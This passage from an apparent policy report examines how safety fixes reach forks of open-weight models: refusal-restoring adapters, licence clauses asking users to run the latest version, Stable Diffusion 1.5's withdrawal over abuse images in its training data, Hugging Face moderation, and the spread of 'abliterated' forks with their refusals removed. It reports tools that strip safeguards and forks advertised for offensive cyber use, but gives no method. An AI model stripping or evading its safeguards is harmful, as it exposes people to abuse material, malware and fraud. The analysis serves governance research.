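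Another of their experiments is directly relevant to the NICT adapter. An adapter trained only on the unaltered base raised the share of safe replies from 9.6% to just 16%, and one trained only on the final, most damaged copy had no benefit. The full procedure reached 100%. The Safety Direction Adapter also comes from the unaltered base alone. Its direction differs from a trained adapter, so the result may not carry over, but it would be sensible to try averaging directions from several altered copies.

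No one has yet run TRACE on the tests that caused problems for the other patches. Li and colleagues tested it on forks from their own laboratory, using plainly harmful safety prompts, and left over-refusal on borderline requests to future work. They trained the adapter to answer every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, which may well make a model refuse too often. Finding out would require running TRACE on prompts like those in NICT's acceptance score.

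### Who would apply the patch, and who would keep it

Under Han and Takahashi's approach, the deploying company identifies the fork's base, which is difficult if the maker hasn't declared it, and loads the matching adapter from a library with one entry per model family. The company then decides under its own policy whether to ship the patched model or block it. For high-stakes uses, Han and Takahashi require the company to test the fork with and without the patch first. They treat attaching the patch untested as a stopgap for less serious uses.

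A deployer can therefore patch even an abandoned fork, where no one would answer a request like the conversion bot's. But each deployer has to hear about the patch and test it separately, and anyone who downloads the fork from Hugging Face still gets the unpatched version.

Testing a fork is also more work than patching it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, argues that reliably estimating a fine-tune's safety takes several rounds of both training and testing. Someone who has downloaded a stranger's fork can repeat the tests but usually not the training.

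Under TRACE, a different party decides whether to apply the patch. Li and colleagues designed it for companies that retrain models for customers and keep the resulting weights on their own servers. The company applies the patch to every customer's model, and customers cannot remove it because they have no access to the weights. The company therefore has the strongest kind of formal authority over the patch, but loses it once the weights are public.

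Someone would also have to maintain the library, and the NICT paper doesn't propose who. The original developer is an obvious candidate. Meta knows its instruct model best and could publish an adapter beside it, as an ordinary file in its own repository. But Meta would have to admit that forks of its model need one, and keep the file up to date for a model it has since replaced. Hugging Face could attach adapters to every fork tagged as part of a model family. A repackager such as Unsloth could build the patch into the copies it already distributes, which would reach people who have never loaded an adapter.

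Companies that sell safety tools are another possibility. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a library for auditing and repairing forks that have drifted from their base's safety. Lexsi Labs licenses the library free of charge for research, evaluation, education and audit, but bars uses that weaken a deployed model's safeguards. Commercial use requires a separate agreement, so a law firm that wanted to repair the model behind a paid service would have to negotiate one first. A small firm using a free fork seems unlikely to do that.

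Whoever keeps the library has to persuade strangers to load its files, and the NICT adapter is easier to check than a safety fine-tune. NICT calculates it from a public model and a list of prompts, so anyone with the same code and prompts could repeat the calculation in minutes and compare the results. This would expose a tampered file, but it wouldn't establish that the patch helps a particular fork. NICT plans to publish the code if a journal or conference accepts the paper.

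Adapters that strengthen refusals could also help people weaken them, so Han and Takahashi intend to release theirs in stages, after a review for misuse. The review is reasonable, but it would slow down a library that needs a new adapter whenever a popular base model appears. The adapters aren't interchangeable, because the directions for Llama and Qwen are almost unrelated (their cosine is about −0.05). Even within a family, some forks don't fit. The maker of one 27-billion-weight Qwen fork had pruned it, cutting out part of the network, so the patch attached only where the matrices still had their original shape.

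An owner deciding whether to build the patch into a fork would look at that fork's own results, which vary widely. The two function-calling Llama forks gained 4.1 and 5.7 points on average, which many owners would accept. CyberXP lost 1.1 points, code-instruct 2.0 and Vikhr-Instruct 1.8. On Vikhr-Instruct, the patch raised safety by half a point but lowered acceptance by 4.8 points and cyber by 2.4, so its owner would be right to reject it. CyberXP's users are presumably security staff, who have good reasons to ask about attacks all day. They would notice extra refusals at once, while the harm the patch prevents would mostly fall on people the owner never meets.

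A keeper could make the patch more attractive by publishing two adapters per family, one built with the suspicious-sounding harmless prompts and one with the everyday instructions, along with results for the most popular forks. With only one adapter, the keeper's choice of prompts determines how often every patched fork refuses. An owner who applies the patch would also need to retest the fork after any further training, since *SafeTune* lists as an open question whether such repairs survive repeated fine-tuning.

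## Licences that ask users to run the latest version

Deployers and fork owners are free to ignore a patch like NICT's. A developer could try to change that through the terms of the model's licence. Several well-known licences from 2022 to 2024 included an instruction for users to keep up with the developer's releases.

The clause asking users to run the latest version goes back to BigScience, an open research collaboration that built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which lets people use and modify the model but bans a list of harmful uses. In clause 7, BigScience reserved the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, to update the model electronically and to modify its output through updates. The clause ends: "You shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." BigScience (2022)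 adapted the licence for other developers' models that August as Open RAIL-M, and a further version covered image models such as Stable Diffusion.

According to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, the drafters wanted users to move to a corrected version if a model turned out to have a critical failure that could cause unforeseen harm. But they didn't write that limit into the clause, so it also applied to releases that were merely newer. People in the AI community objected that it could force users to pay for switching to every new version, even a worse one.

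Later OpenRAIL licences, including OpenRAIL++-M and *CodeML OpenRAIL-M v0.1*, dropped the duty to run the latest version. The CodeML licence, which covers code-writing models and is dated 22 December 2022, kept the developer's three powers. Version 1 of the licence from BigCode, the project behind CodeML, also dropped the duty and kept only the power to restrict use that breaks the licence, according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences.

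### Gemma's forty-day clause

Google released Gemma on 21 February 2024. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) calls it an "open model" and explains that such models come with their developer's own terms, which may not be an open-source licence. On the day of release, Willison (2024), in *Gemma*, noticed that Google's terms included the requirement that "you must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". He then found nearly the same sentence in the Stable Diffusion and BigScience licences. Google probably worked from one of them, since its terms also share BigScience's unusual phrase about restricting use "remotely or otherwise".

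Google soon removed the duty. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024), last modified on 1 April, state only that Google may update Gemma from time to time. Going by the dates on the two documents, the duty lasted forty days. On 9 April, Warkentin and Fine (2024) announced in *Gemma Family Expands with Models Tailored for Developers and Researchers* that Google had listened to developers and updated the terms "to provide more flexibility". They didn't mention the clause, but its removal fits that description.

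Google has not restored the duty. Its *Terms of Use archive* lists only two versions before March 2025, those of February and April 2024. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2025) and *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) both contain the short sentence from the April 2024 version.

However, corrections to a licence can fail to reach repackaged copies of a model, just as corrections to the model can, and some copies of Gemma still carry the old terms. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a library of converted models. Its *gemma:7b* is a four-bit copy of Gemma 1.1 with the terms of 21 February 2024 attached. Someone who reads those terms could reasonably think they have to keep up with Google's releases, two years after Google dropped the requirement.

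### What a law firm would have to do

Suppose Heron's licence combines Google's February sentence with the definitions and other terms of the April version. The company publishes a corrected Heron that no longer produces instructions for forging prescriptions, but the law firm is still running its fine-tune of the old model.

The firm could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it, because the update sentence mentions only "Gemma" and the firm runs a derivative. Google's terms define "Gemma" as the models that Google lists, and "Model Derivatives" as modified versions, works based on Gemma and models trained to imitate it. The company could reply that the fork contains Heron's weights in altered form, and that the terms bind anyone who uses "any portion or element" of the model. The firm seems to have the better argument, because Google wrote "Gemma or Model Derivatives" elsewhere in the terms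 when it meant both. On this reading, the duty covers people who run the original model, for whom updating is easiest, but not those who run a fork with retrained weights.

If a court agreed with the company instead, the firm would have to make "reasonable efforts", which Google's terms don't define. For an adapter, the firm could load it on the corrected Heron and test it, and that would be hard to call an unreasonable effort. It is less clear whether the firm would have to retrain. If it still has its contract data and the training takes one night on a rented machine, a court might well expect it to try, given what the old model will output. If a contractor did the training and deleted the data, the firm would have to collect and label contracts again, which is probably more than the clause requires.

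Users also only have to make an effort to run the latest version. If a firm retrained on the new Heron, found that the result misread contracts and went back to its old fork, it would probably have complied, even though the old fork would still explain how to forge prescriptions.

The clause is also weak because it concerns the version a user runs, and newer versions aren't always safer, as with DeepSeek's V3.1. A firm would have met the duty by moving to a newer and less safe Heron, but not by putting a good filter in front of the old one, even though the filter would have dealt with the prescriptions.

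People who build on the law firm's fork are even harder to reach. Under Google's terms, anyone who shares a derivative must give recipients a copy of the terms, mark the files they changed and include the use restrictions in any agreement of their own. *CodeML OpenRAIL-M v0.1* has similar rules. Under both, the use restrictions are the only terms that the fork's owner must make enforceable in a new licence. The law firm could therefore publish its fork under a licence that doesn't mention updates. People who downloaded it would also receive Heron's original terms, but would have even less reason than the firm to think the update sentence applied to them.

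### The case for staying on an old version

Willison disliked the clause because people run their own models partly to avoid updates. If a developer changes a hosted model, prompts that a user has tested can stop working. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-4o users an update they hadn't chosen, which made the model flatter them. A firm with its own copy can test an update before anyone relies on it, and keep the old version if it prefers.

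This objection is strong against a duty that covers every release, but weaker when the old version has a dangerous fault, because the user gets the stability while others may suffer the harm. The BigScience drafters had that situation in mind and could have written a narrower clause. For example, the duty could have applied only after the developer announced a critical fault, given users a fixed period to respond, and let them use a filter or a patch instead of the new version. Users could then have kept the old weights, which would have answered most of the objection. The later OpenRAIL drafters and Google deleted the duty instead of narrowing it.

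### How a developer could enforce it

The RAIL Initiative recommends that a developer who finds a breach first write to the user, then ask the host to take the model down, and go to court only in exceptional cases. It expects hosts to cooperate because they can't risk carrying unlawful material. The three hypothetical examples in its FAQ include two forks published without the required use restrictions and one model put to a banned use, but no user who stayed on an old version.

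That would be much harder to detect. Anyone can see when a fork on Hugging Face has the wrong licence, but if the company corrected Heron under the same name, it couldn't tell from the fork's family tag whether the law firm had started from the old weights or the new ones. If the firm never published its fork, the company would have nothing to inspect.

A licence clause that lets the developer restrict use remotely doesn't help when a firm runs the model on its own server, which the developer can't reach. The clause could matter on a service the developer controls, but the developer would hardly need it there to cut somebody off.

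Under a harsher provision, Google may also end the agreement if a user breaches any term, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. Under the Heron licence, the law firm could lose its fork for failing to update. But Heron's developer would first have to learn which version the firm was running and, if the firm resisted, show that it had not made reasonable efforts to update. Few developers would investigate and pursue a law firm they had never heard of.

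A developer can also respond to a fault by changing what people may do with the model. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists the banned uses, and Google reserves the right to revise it. If Heron's developer had the same power and discovered that the model gave dangerous advice about medicines, it could ban medical use the same day, before a corrected model was ready. The ban would also apply to forks, since the policy covers derivatives, but it would protect people only where fork owners and deployers read the new policy and obeyed it.

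### Licences loosen along the family

All these terms depend on fork owners passing them on. Laufer and colleagues used their map of Hugging Face to compare licence tags across 320,065 links between a parent model and a fork. The tag changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000.

When forks changed licence, they mostly moved in one direction. For each pair of the twenty most common licences, the researchers counted which way forks switched more often, then looked for the ranking that fit the most of these directions. If forks switched at random, the best ranking would fit only about half. The one they found fits 132 of 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes. Forks tend to move from licences early in the ranking to later ones. Gemma's licence comes first, followed by two Llama licences and two OpenRAIL ones, while Creative Commons and other open licences mostly come near the end.

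The ranking runs only roughly from strict to loose. The tag "openrail", for instance, is sixteenth of the twenty, after MIT and Apache 2.0. But forks of Gemma most often switched to those two licences, neither of which has Gemma's list of banned uses. The researchers conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement.

The 14.98% is not a rate of violations, because some licences allow the switch, and Google lets the owner of a Gemma fork add different terms as long as they don't conflict with its own. An owner may also have tagged a fork "Apache 2.0" to describe their own contribution and put Google's terms in a separate file, or picked the tag without thinking. But somebody who finds the fork through its tag will believe they can use it for anything. If Heron's fork carried an MIT tag, a deployer would have no reason to look for a duty to update or a ban on medical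 use.

### Gemma 4 and the Apache licence

Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), published on 2 April, announced a switch to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, for the new models. Many Gemma forks had already made the same switch. By then, according to Google, people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants.

Google's reasons were that developers would gain autonomy to modify the models however they wanted, control from running them privately on their own machines, and clarity from well-understood terms, "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Developers could already run earlier Gemma models privately and locally, so the changes are in autonomy and clarity. Google doesn't say in the announcement what it would do about a dangerous fork.

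Google gave up several powers it has over older models when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. The licence has no policy of banned uses, so Google has none to enforce, revise or make fork owners impose on their own users. Google also can't end a user's licence and demand that they delete the model because of how they used it. Fork owners who redistribute Gemma 4 still have to include the Apache licence and mark the files they changed, but those duties concern credit and labelling.

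The switch changed little for safety fixes, because Google had dropped the duty to update two years earlier, but it did reduce Google's influence over hosts. If somebody builds a fraud tool from an older Gemma model, Google can ask Hugging Face to remove the fork for breaking Gemma's terms. With a Gemma 4 fork, Google would have to rely on the host's rules or on the law.

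## Stable Diffusion 1.5: a safer successor and a withdrawn original

A developer without a useful licence clause can still withdraw a hazardous model and release a safer replacement, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends. People tried both with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, describes the model's origins. Runway, a New York company, released version 1.5 in October 2022, building on earlier work with a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. The startup Stability AI supplied the computing power.

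According to Hugging Face's *Report: Legal issue(s)*, Stability AI asked the host to take 1.5 down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request. Runway kept the repository, so when Stability AI made the next version, it could not put the new weights there.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after removing sexual images from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote on Discord, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. NSFW, "not safe for work", here mostly means sexual. A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual scenes can combine them, and leaving either kind of image out of the training data would reduce that risk.

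The company also replaced the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. Version 1.5 used OpenAI's encoder, and 2.0 used one from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes AI datasets. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, credits the new encoder with better image quality. But users could no longer get pictures in the style of particular artists, such as the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and celebrities became harder to generate. Mostaque said that Stability AI hadn't removed any artists and that OpenAI's encoder had been trained on more of their work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* claims instead that the company deleted modern artists' names from the image labels, and calls this the change that angered people most.

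Within days, PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) reported that many users had complained. Some accused Stability AI of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Stability AI had combined a child-safety measure with the removal of something popular and harmless, so even people who had no objection to the safety measure had a reason to stay on 1.5.

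Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune 2.0 on whatever content they missed, because adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it. He was right, but anyone could also use fine-tuning to undo the safety measure.

Stability AI soon loosened the filter. It announced version 2.1 in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), and Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* describes the training. The filter excluded images whose punsafe score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image is unsafe, was above a threshold. The threshold for 2.0 was 0.1. To make 2.1, Stability AI trained 2.0 for another 55,000 steps at that threshold, then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. LAION later chose a threshold of 0.45 to remove most sexual images from its own data, so a threshold of 0.98 probably let many such images back in.

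The evidence that people stayed on 1.5 is indirect but consistent. In August 2024, Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* had about 11,200 likes on Hugging Face. More than a year later, Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2* had 1,910 and its *stable-diffusion-2-1* had 4,030. A count of fine-tunes by version would be better evidence than likes, which measure popularity. Thorn's investigators also found in 2024 that offenders still mostly used models derived from 1.5.

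People who had built on 1.5 also had a practical reason to stay. Adapters made for 1.5 don't fit 2.0, because 2.0's image generator expects input from a different encoder, so their makers would have had to retrain them. The Stable Diffusion licence contained the sentence about making reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but evidently few people switched because of it.

### From Stanford's finding to Runway's removal

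Developers trained Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the public web. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* summarises a December 2023 report that found known child sexual abuse images in the dataset. Without viewing the images, the researchers compared their digital fingerprints with those that child-protection organisations keep of known abuse images, and asked the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to confirm matches where possible. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse*, they found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outsiders validated about a third of them.

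LAION, which says it heard of the report from the press and not from Stanford, took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and announced a safety review (LAION, 2023). The Stanford report also advised developers to deprecate models trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them "where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway left Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face for another eight months.

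It removed the model on Thursday 29 August 2024. The next day, LAION (2024) published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned dataset without 2,236 suspect links, including the 1,008 Stanford had validated. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the clean-up and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

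Runway explained its removal that Friday as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". Runway did not mention child abuse or Stanford's finding in its explanation. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had recently asked Runway why the model was still public, and it disappeared days later. The timing suggests that his question had some effect, though the company may have already planned the removal. Thorn reports that Hugging Face told Harris and his co-author David Willner that it had not taken the model down itself.

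### Why the cleaned dataset didn't repair the model

LAION-5B is a list of links, so deleting a line removes everything the line contributed. People with an old copy can apply the fix without downloading the whole new list, by comparing their copy with Re-LAION-5B and deleting whatever the new version lacks. LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few of the removed links lead to illegal images. LAION can only urge people to update their copies.

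A model has no such lines to delete. Training changes its weights a little at a time:

new weights = old weights − r × g(old weights, batch)

Here a batch is a small group of training images, *r* sets the size of each step, and *g* measures how the model's error on that batch changes as each weight changes. If batch 1,000 contained an abuse image, that image altered the weights, and the training software calculated every later change from altered weights. Even someone who had recorded the change from batch 1,000 couldn't subtract it at the end, because all the later changes would have been different without it. To get the weights that clean data would have produced, a developer has to train the model again on clean data.

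Nobody knows how much those images affected 1.5. The 1,008 validated links were 0.000017% of the dataset. According to the Stanford paper, as quoted by 404 Media, the images probably influence a model's output, but don't necessarily change it drastically beyond what the model can do by combining the concepts of sexual activity and children. The paper also warns that repeated copies of an image could reinforce a particular victim's likeness. Even a small influence of this kind would seriously harm that victim.

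Retraining without the known abuse images would remove their influence, but not the model's ability to combine concepts, which was Mostaque's concern in 2022. LAION published two versions of the cleaned dataset. Besides the known matches, the "research" version leaves out images that have both a punsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in their captions, about 65 million in all. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million, including most of the sexual images. A developer who wanted a safer replacement for 1.5 would need the "research-safe" version.

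### Broken addresses and new copies

Many programs loaded 1.5 from Runway's repository on Hugging Face, and these began to fail. Some people also couldn't load forks saved on their own machines, because Hugging Face's image-generation library, Diffusers, could load a fork from a single file but fetched the settings for that file from Runway's repository. People who had saved a copy of the repository could still load their forks. On 30 August, dn6, a Diffusers developer, advised everyone else to use the settings from DreamShaper, another 1.5 model, while the developers worked on a fix.

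A community account with one member republished Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face within nine days of the original's withdrawal. The account's page, *SD v1.5*, shows that it last updated its copy on 7 September 2024. In November 2025 the page listed 2.36 million downloads over the preceding month, not far below the figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a much newer model. Many of these downloads were probably automated, but they show how much software had moved to the new address.

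In *Change model repo id*, hysts, a member of Hugging Face's staff, replaced Runway's address with the community account's in the code of a demonstration. On Hugging Face's forum, a user who got an error at the old address asked for access in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, and another user recommended the community account's copy. In June 2026, Xorbits' documentation page *stable-diffusion-v1.5* still gave Runway's address.

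Comfy-Org, which makes the popular image-generation program ComfyUI, keeps another copy. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes one file as identical to Runway's and says the organisation preserves it for purposes such as testing old models. That copy was online in June 2026. A third copy, with Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in late August 2026 and was labelled a mirror of the deprecated repository. The main community copy is probably still available too, since another Hugging Face page from the same week links to it as the source of a converted version.

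Stability AI's repositories for the safer successor, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, also disappeared from Hugging Face in late 2025, for reasons that are unclear. *Repository Not Found for url*, a post on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI, describes how a student's course exercise stopped working that December as a result. As with the original, there are unofficial copies, including Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, which was online in September 2026.

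### What withdrawal can and can't do

Thorn's account of how offenders use 1.5 gives little reason to expect that Runway's removal of the model will do much to stop them. On the dark-web forums Thorn studied, the most popular tools for making abuse images are derivatives of 1.5 trained further on adult sexual images, mostly by hobbyists and informal groups. Some offenders then add adapters trained on real abuse images. None of these people need Runway's repository once they have the files. Thorn describes offenders as highly driven and often technically skilled, so losing that source is unlikely to delay them.

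Withdrawal is more likely to stop a casual user, who looks for a model at its usual address and gives up when it isn't there. For 1.5, that effect can't have lasted long, because the community copy had almost the same name and strangers directed people to it. DeepInfra's *Stable-Diffusion-v1-5* shows that a commercial service was still offering the model to customers in September 2025, with no download needed. Those who lost time were mostly people with a legitimate use for the model, such as the developers who had to repair their software.

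The removal may still have prevented some abuse, but there are no figures to show it. Thorn estimates that about 1% of the abuse files shared in the communities it sampled were photorealistic AI images, and that this share has been fairly stable since June 2023. It recommends publishing such figures from before and after each safety measure. Comparing the months before and after August 2024 would be a reasonable test of the removal, though other new models would complicate it.

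Runway could also have influenced hosts by publicly attributing the withdrawal to abuse images in the training data, which would have made it awkward for them to keep hosting the model. But Runway cited a lack of maintenance, which gave hosts no reason to delete their copies, and the model's licence allows redistribution. In late 2024 Thorn found no sign that GitHub, the model-sharing site Civitai or their users had removed 1.5.

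Hugging Face did act when it had a clearer reason. Thorn reported what appeared to be a copy of the original LAION-5B on the site, and Hugging Face disabled access after its moderation process. Thorn wants hosts to do the same with 1.5 and its derivatives until somebody rebuilds them without abuse images in the training data. This seems right for copies of 1.5 itself. Comfy-Org concedes that the model is several generations out of date, so most lawful users would lose little. The derivatives are a harder case, because many have nothing to do with sexual images and their owners would lose work they can't easily redo on another base model.

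Exact copies are also the easiest for a host to find. Comfy-Org's main file has the same hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, as Runway's, so a host could search its whole site for that hash. The search would miss the lower-precision version that Comfy-Org keeps beside it, since changing the precision changes the hash. The host would also need a rule that lets it remove a model for what the model can do, and Hugging Face's rules cover only some such cases.

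## Hugging Face's rules on models with their safeguards removed

Runway itself removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but a host can also remove a model against its owner's wishes. That power matters most for forks made to get rid of a model's refusals, because their owners will never accept a fix that restores them. If Heron's developer released a corrected version, the owner of such a fork could still publish a new fork of it without the correction.

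Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, claims to have stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of a Financial Times investigation. Gemma 4 is under the Apache licence, so Google has little basis for challenging such a fork other than the host's rules.

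### What Hugging Face bans

Anyone who uses Hugging Face accepts its content policy as part of the terms of service, according to *Content Policy Incorporated into Terms of Service* by ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms. This gives Hugging Face formal authority over every repository owner. The version of the policy on its site in August 2026, dated 10 April 2025, bans any sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, and fraudulent or deceptive material such as phishing. The policy also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker's (2026) article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

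Hugging Face appears to have no rule against removing a model's safeguards as such, and the word "designed" in its rules can be interpreted broadly. A fork that answers every question will write malicious code on request, but its maker can still say, perhaps truthfully, that they designed it for fiction writers frustrated by refusals.

One clause, as quoted by ConductAtlas, seems to go further. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals raises that risk. In the Financial Times tests, an altered version of Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. On a plain reading, a great many altered models break this rule. But ConductAtlas labels the clause as a duty of Australian users, so it may apply more narrowly than the quoted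 sentence suggests, and Hugging Face evidently doesn't use it to remove altered models in general.

The same clause could help a fix spread. If Heron's developer corrected a fault that caused the model to produce terrorist propaganda, starting from the corrected version would be an obvious "appropriate step" for anyone making a new fork, and Hugging Face could refuse new forks of the uncorrected version. The duty applies before uploading, so it would do little about forks already on the site.

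According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, judging new machine-learning risks case by case. So it could remove an altered model without writing a new rule. It could also put a new rule into effect within two weeks, because users accept a changed policy by continuing to use the site for ten days after the change.

### What happens after a report

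Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a user who reports a repository picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describes the problem, and the site then opens a public discussion in that repository. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), Hugging Face staff asked owners to make reasonable efforts to address such reports. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) adds that the company prefers that owners and users settle disputes between themselves and intervenes "only when necessary". This works well enough for a broken file, because the owner knows the model and wants it to run, but a complaint about a model with its safeguards removed goes first to the person who removed them on purpose.

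If staff step in, they can ask the owner to modify the content, or they can lower its ranking, add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, disable access, restrict interactions, or suspend the account, according to the policy text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. The 2023 newsletter also mentions asking the owner to make a model private or to switch on access requests, so that people need permission to download it. An owner who disagrees can complain by email, but ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face sets no notice period before a suspension and no deadline for answering.

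The "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag is the mildest of these. Visitors see a pop-up and can click "View Content" to continue, or they can turn off these pop-ups in their settings. In 2023 anyone could propose the tag through a pull request, which the repository's owner could accept or reject. Hugging Face's own staff have used this route. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, no-mad proposed the tag to one repository's owner, although the company could have deleted the model.

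### Using these measures to spread a fix

Suppose Heron's developer has published its correction for the forged prescriptions, and Hugging Face wants fork owners to adopt it. Hugging Face could find most of the tagged forks through their metadata and ask each owner to modify the fork. Owners could ignore the request as easily as they ignored the conversion bot, so Hugging Face would probably need a way to enforce it.

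If Hugging Face ranked corrected forks above uncorrected ones in its search results and trending pages, owners who cared about downloads would have a reason to patch. The law firm probably wouldn't care, since it made its fork for its own use. In cases like that, Hugging Face could still warn visitors with a pop-up that the base model has a known fault and link to the patch, without the owner having to do anything. Access requests would also help, since an owner who approves each user knows whom to tell when a fix appears.

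Disabling access to a fork like the law firm's is too harsh, because the owner has done nothing wrong and may no longer have the data to retrain it. Disabling access to a plain copy of the old Heron is easier to defend, because the owner can replace the file in a few minutes.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have used any of these measures to get a developer's safety fix into forks. The nearest case concerns a Space, an app that people use in a browser on Hugging Face's site. In Hugging Face's *Illegal or restricted content*, someone who is evidently a moderator tells the owner of an image app that several people have reported it, asks the owner to "put some guardrails in place", recommends not storing every result, and warns that Hugging Face may act if nothing changes. But the owner had to devise the fix, and the fault was in an app rather than a fork's weights.

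Filters should be easy to add to Spaces, because Hugging Face hosts the running app as well as the files. A filter added there protects every visitor at once, much as OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o for everybody. In a letter of 30 July from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked the company why so few Spaces had filters. She cited tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a woman in a photo. Of nearly 500 Spaces that AI Forensics reviewed, 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

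Hugging Face reportedly conceded a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards, and said it was technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Even if that is right, the company could have stopped ranking those seven apps so highly without filtering anything.

### How many altered models there are

Most counts depend on what uploaders call their models, and "abliterated" is the most common label. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 in July, including models labeled "uncensored" and "heretic". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, which appeared after July, found more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated"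 alone.

These figures aren't strictly comparable. The July count includes two more labels than the May count but is barely higher, so the counters must have used different methods. But the growth since 2024 is too large for differences in method to explain. All the counts miss models whose owners avoid the labels.

Weidmann told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had made more than 3,500 models with his tool since its release the year before, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. He has an interest in the tool looking popular, and the downloads probably came from far fewer than 13 million people.

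The 6,500 models counted in July made up about 0.2% of those on the site. This small share is not very reassuring, because someone looking for an altered model needs only one that works well. Peter Garraghan, who runs the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He may be exaggerating, but the claim is probably close to true of popular models.

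### One removal in October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models. Its uploader had advertised it in the repository's name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic had found in September that GLM-5.3 could develop working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and that, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

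When Stokel-Walker published his article on 11 November, the same uploader still had another altered version of GLM-5.3 on the site, without the words about offence in its name. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The uploader's "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 was also still on the site.

This seems to be a rule about labels. If Hugging Face decides what a model is "designed" for by reading its name, an uploader can comply by choosing a milder name without changing the weights. But labels don't fully explain the result, because Stokel-Walker found other uploaders' models that openly advertised offensive use, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Perhaps nobody had reported those models, or staff hadn't got to them yet.

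Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it removed one and left the others. It also isn't known whether the company asked for the access conditions on the second GLM-5.3 or the uploader chose to add them. Without an explanation, other owners can't tell what would get their own models removed, so the rule won't change much behaviour.

Hugging Face acted more decisively in late November, over malware. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a researcher called Root0ne scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five that carried a Windows trojan or poisoned chat templates. The uploader behind the largest campaign had offered two of them as "uncensored" models. People had downloaded the five 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available on Ollama. Hugging Face acted because the files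 attacked the people who downloaded them, which an inspector can establish from the files, and not because the models lacked refusals.

### Models that Civitai banned

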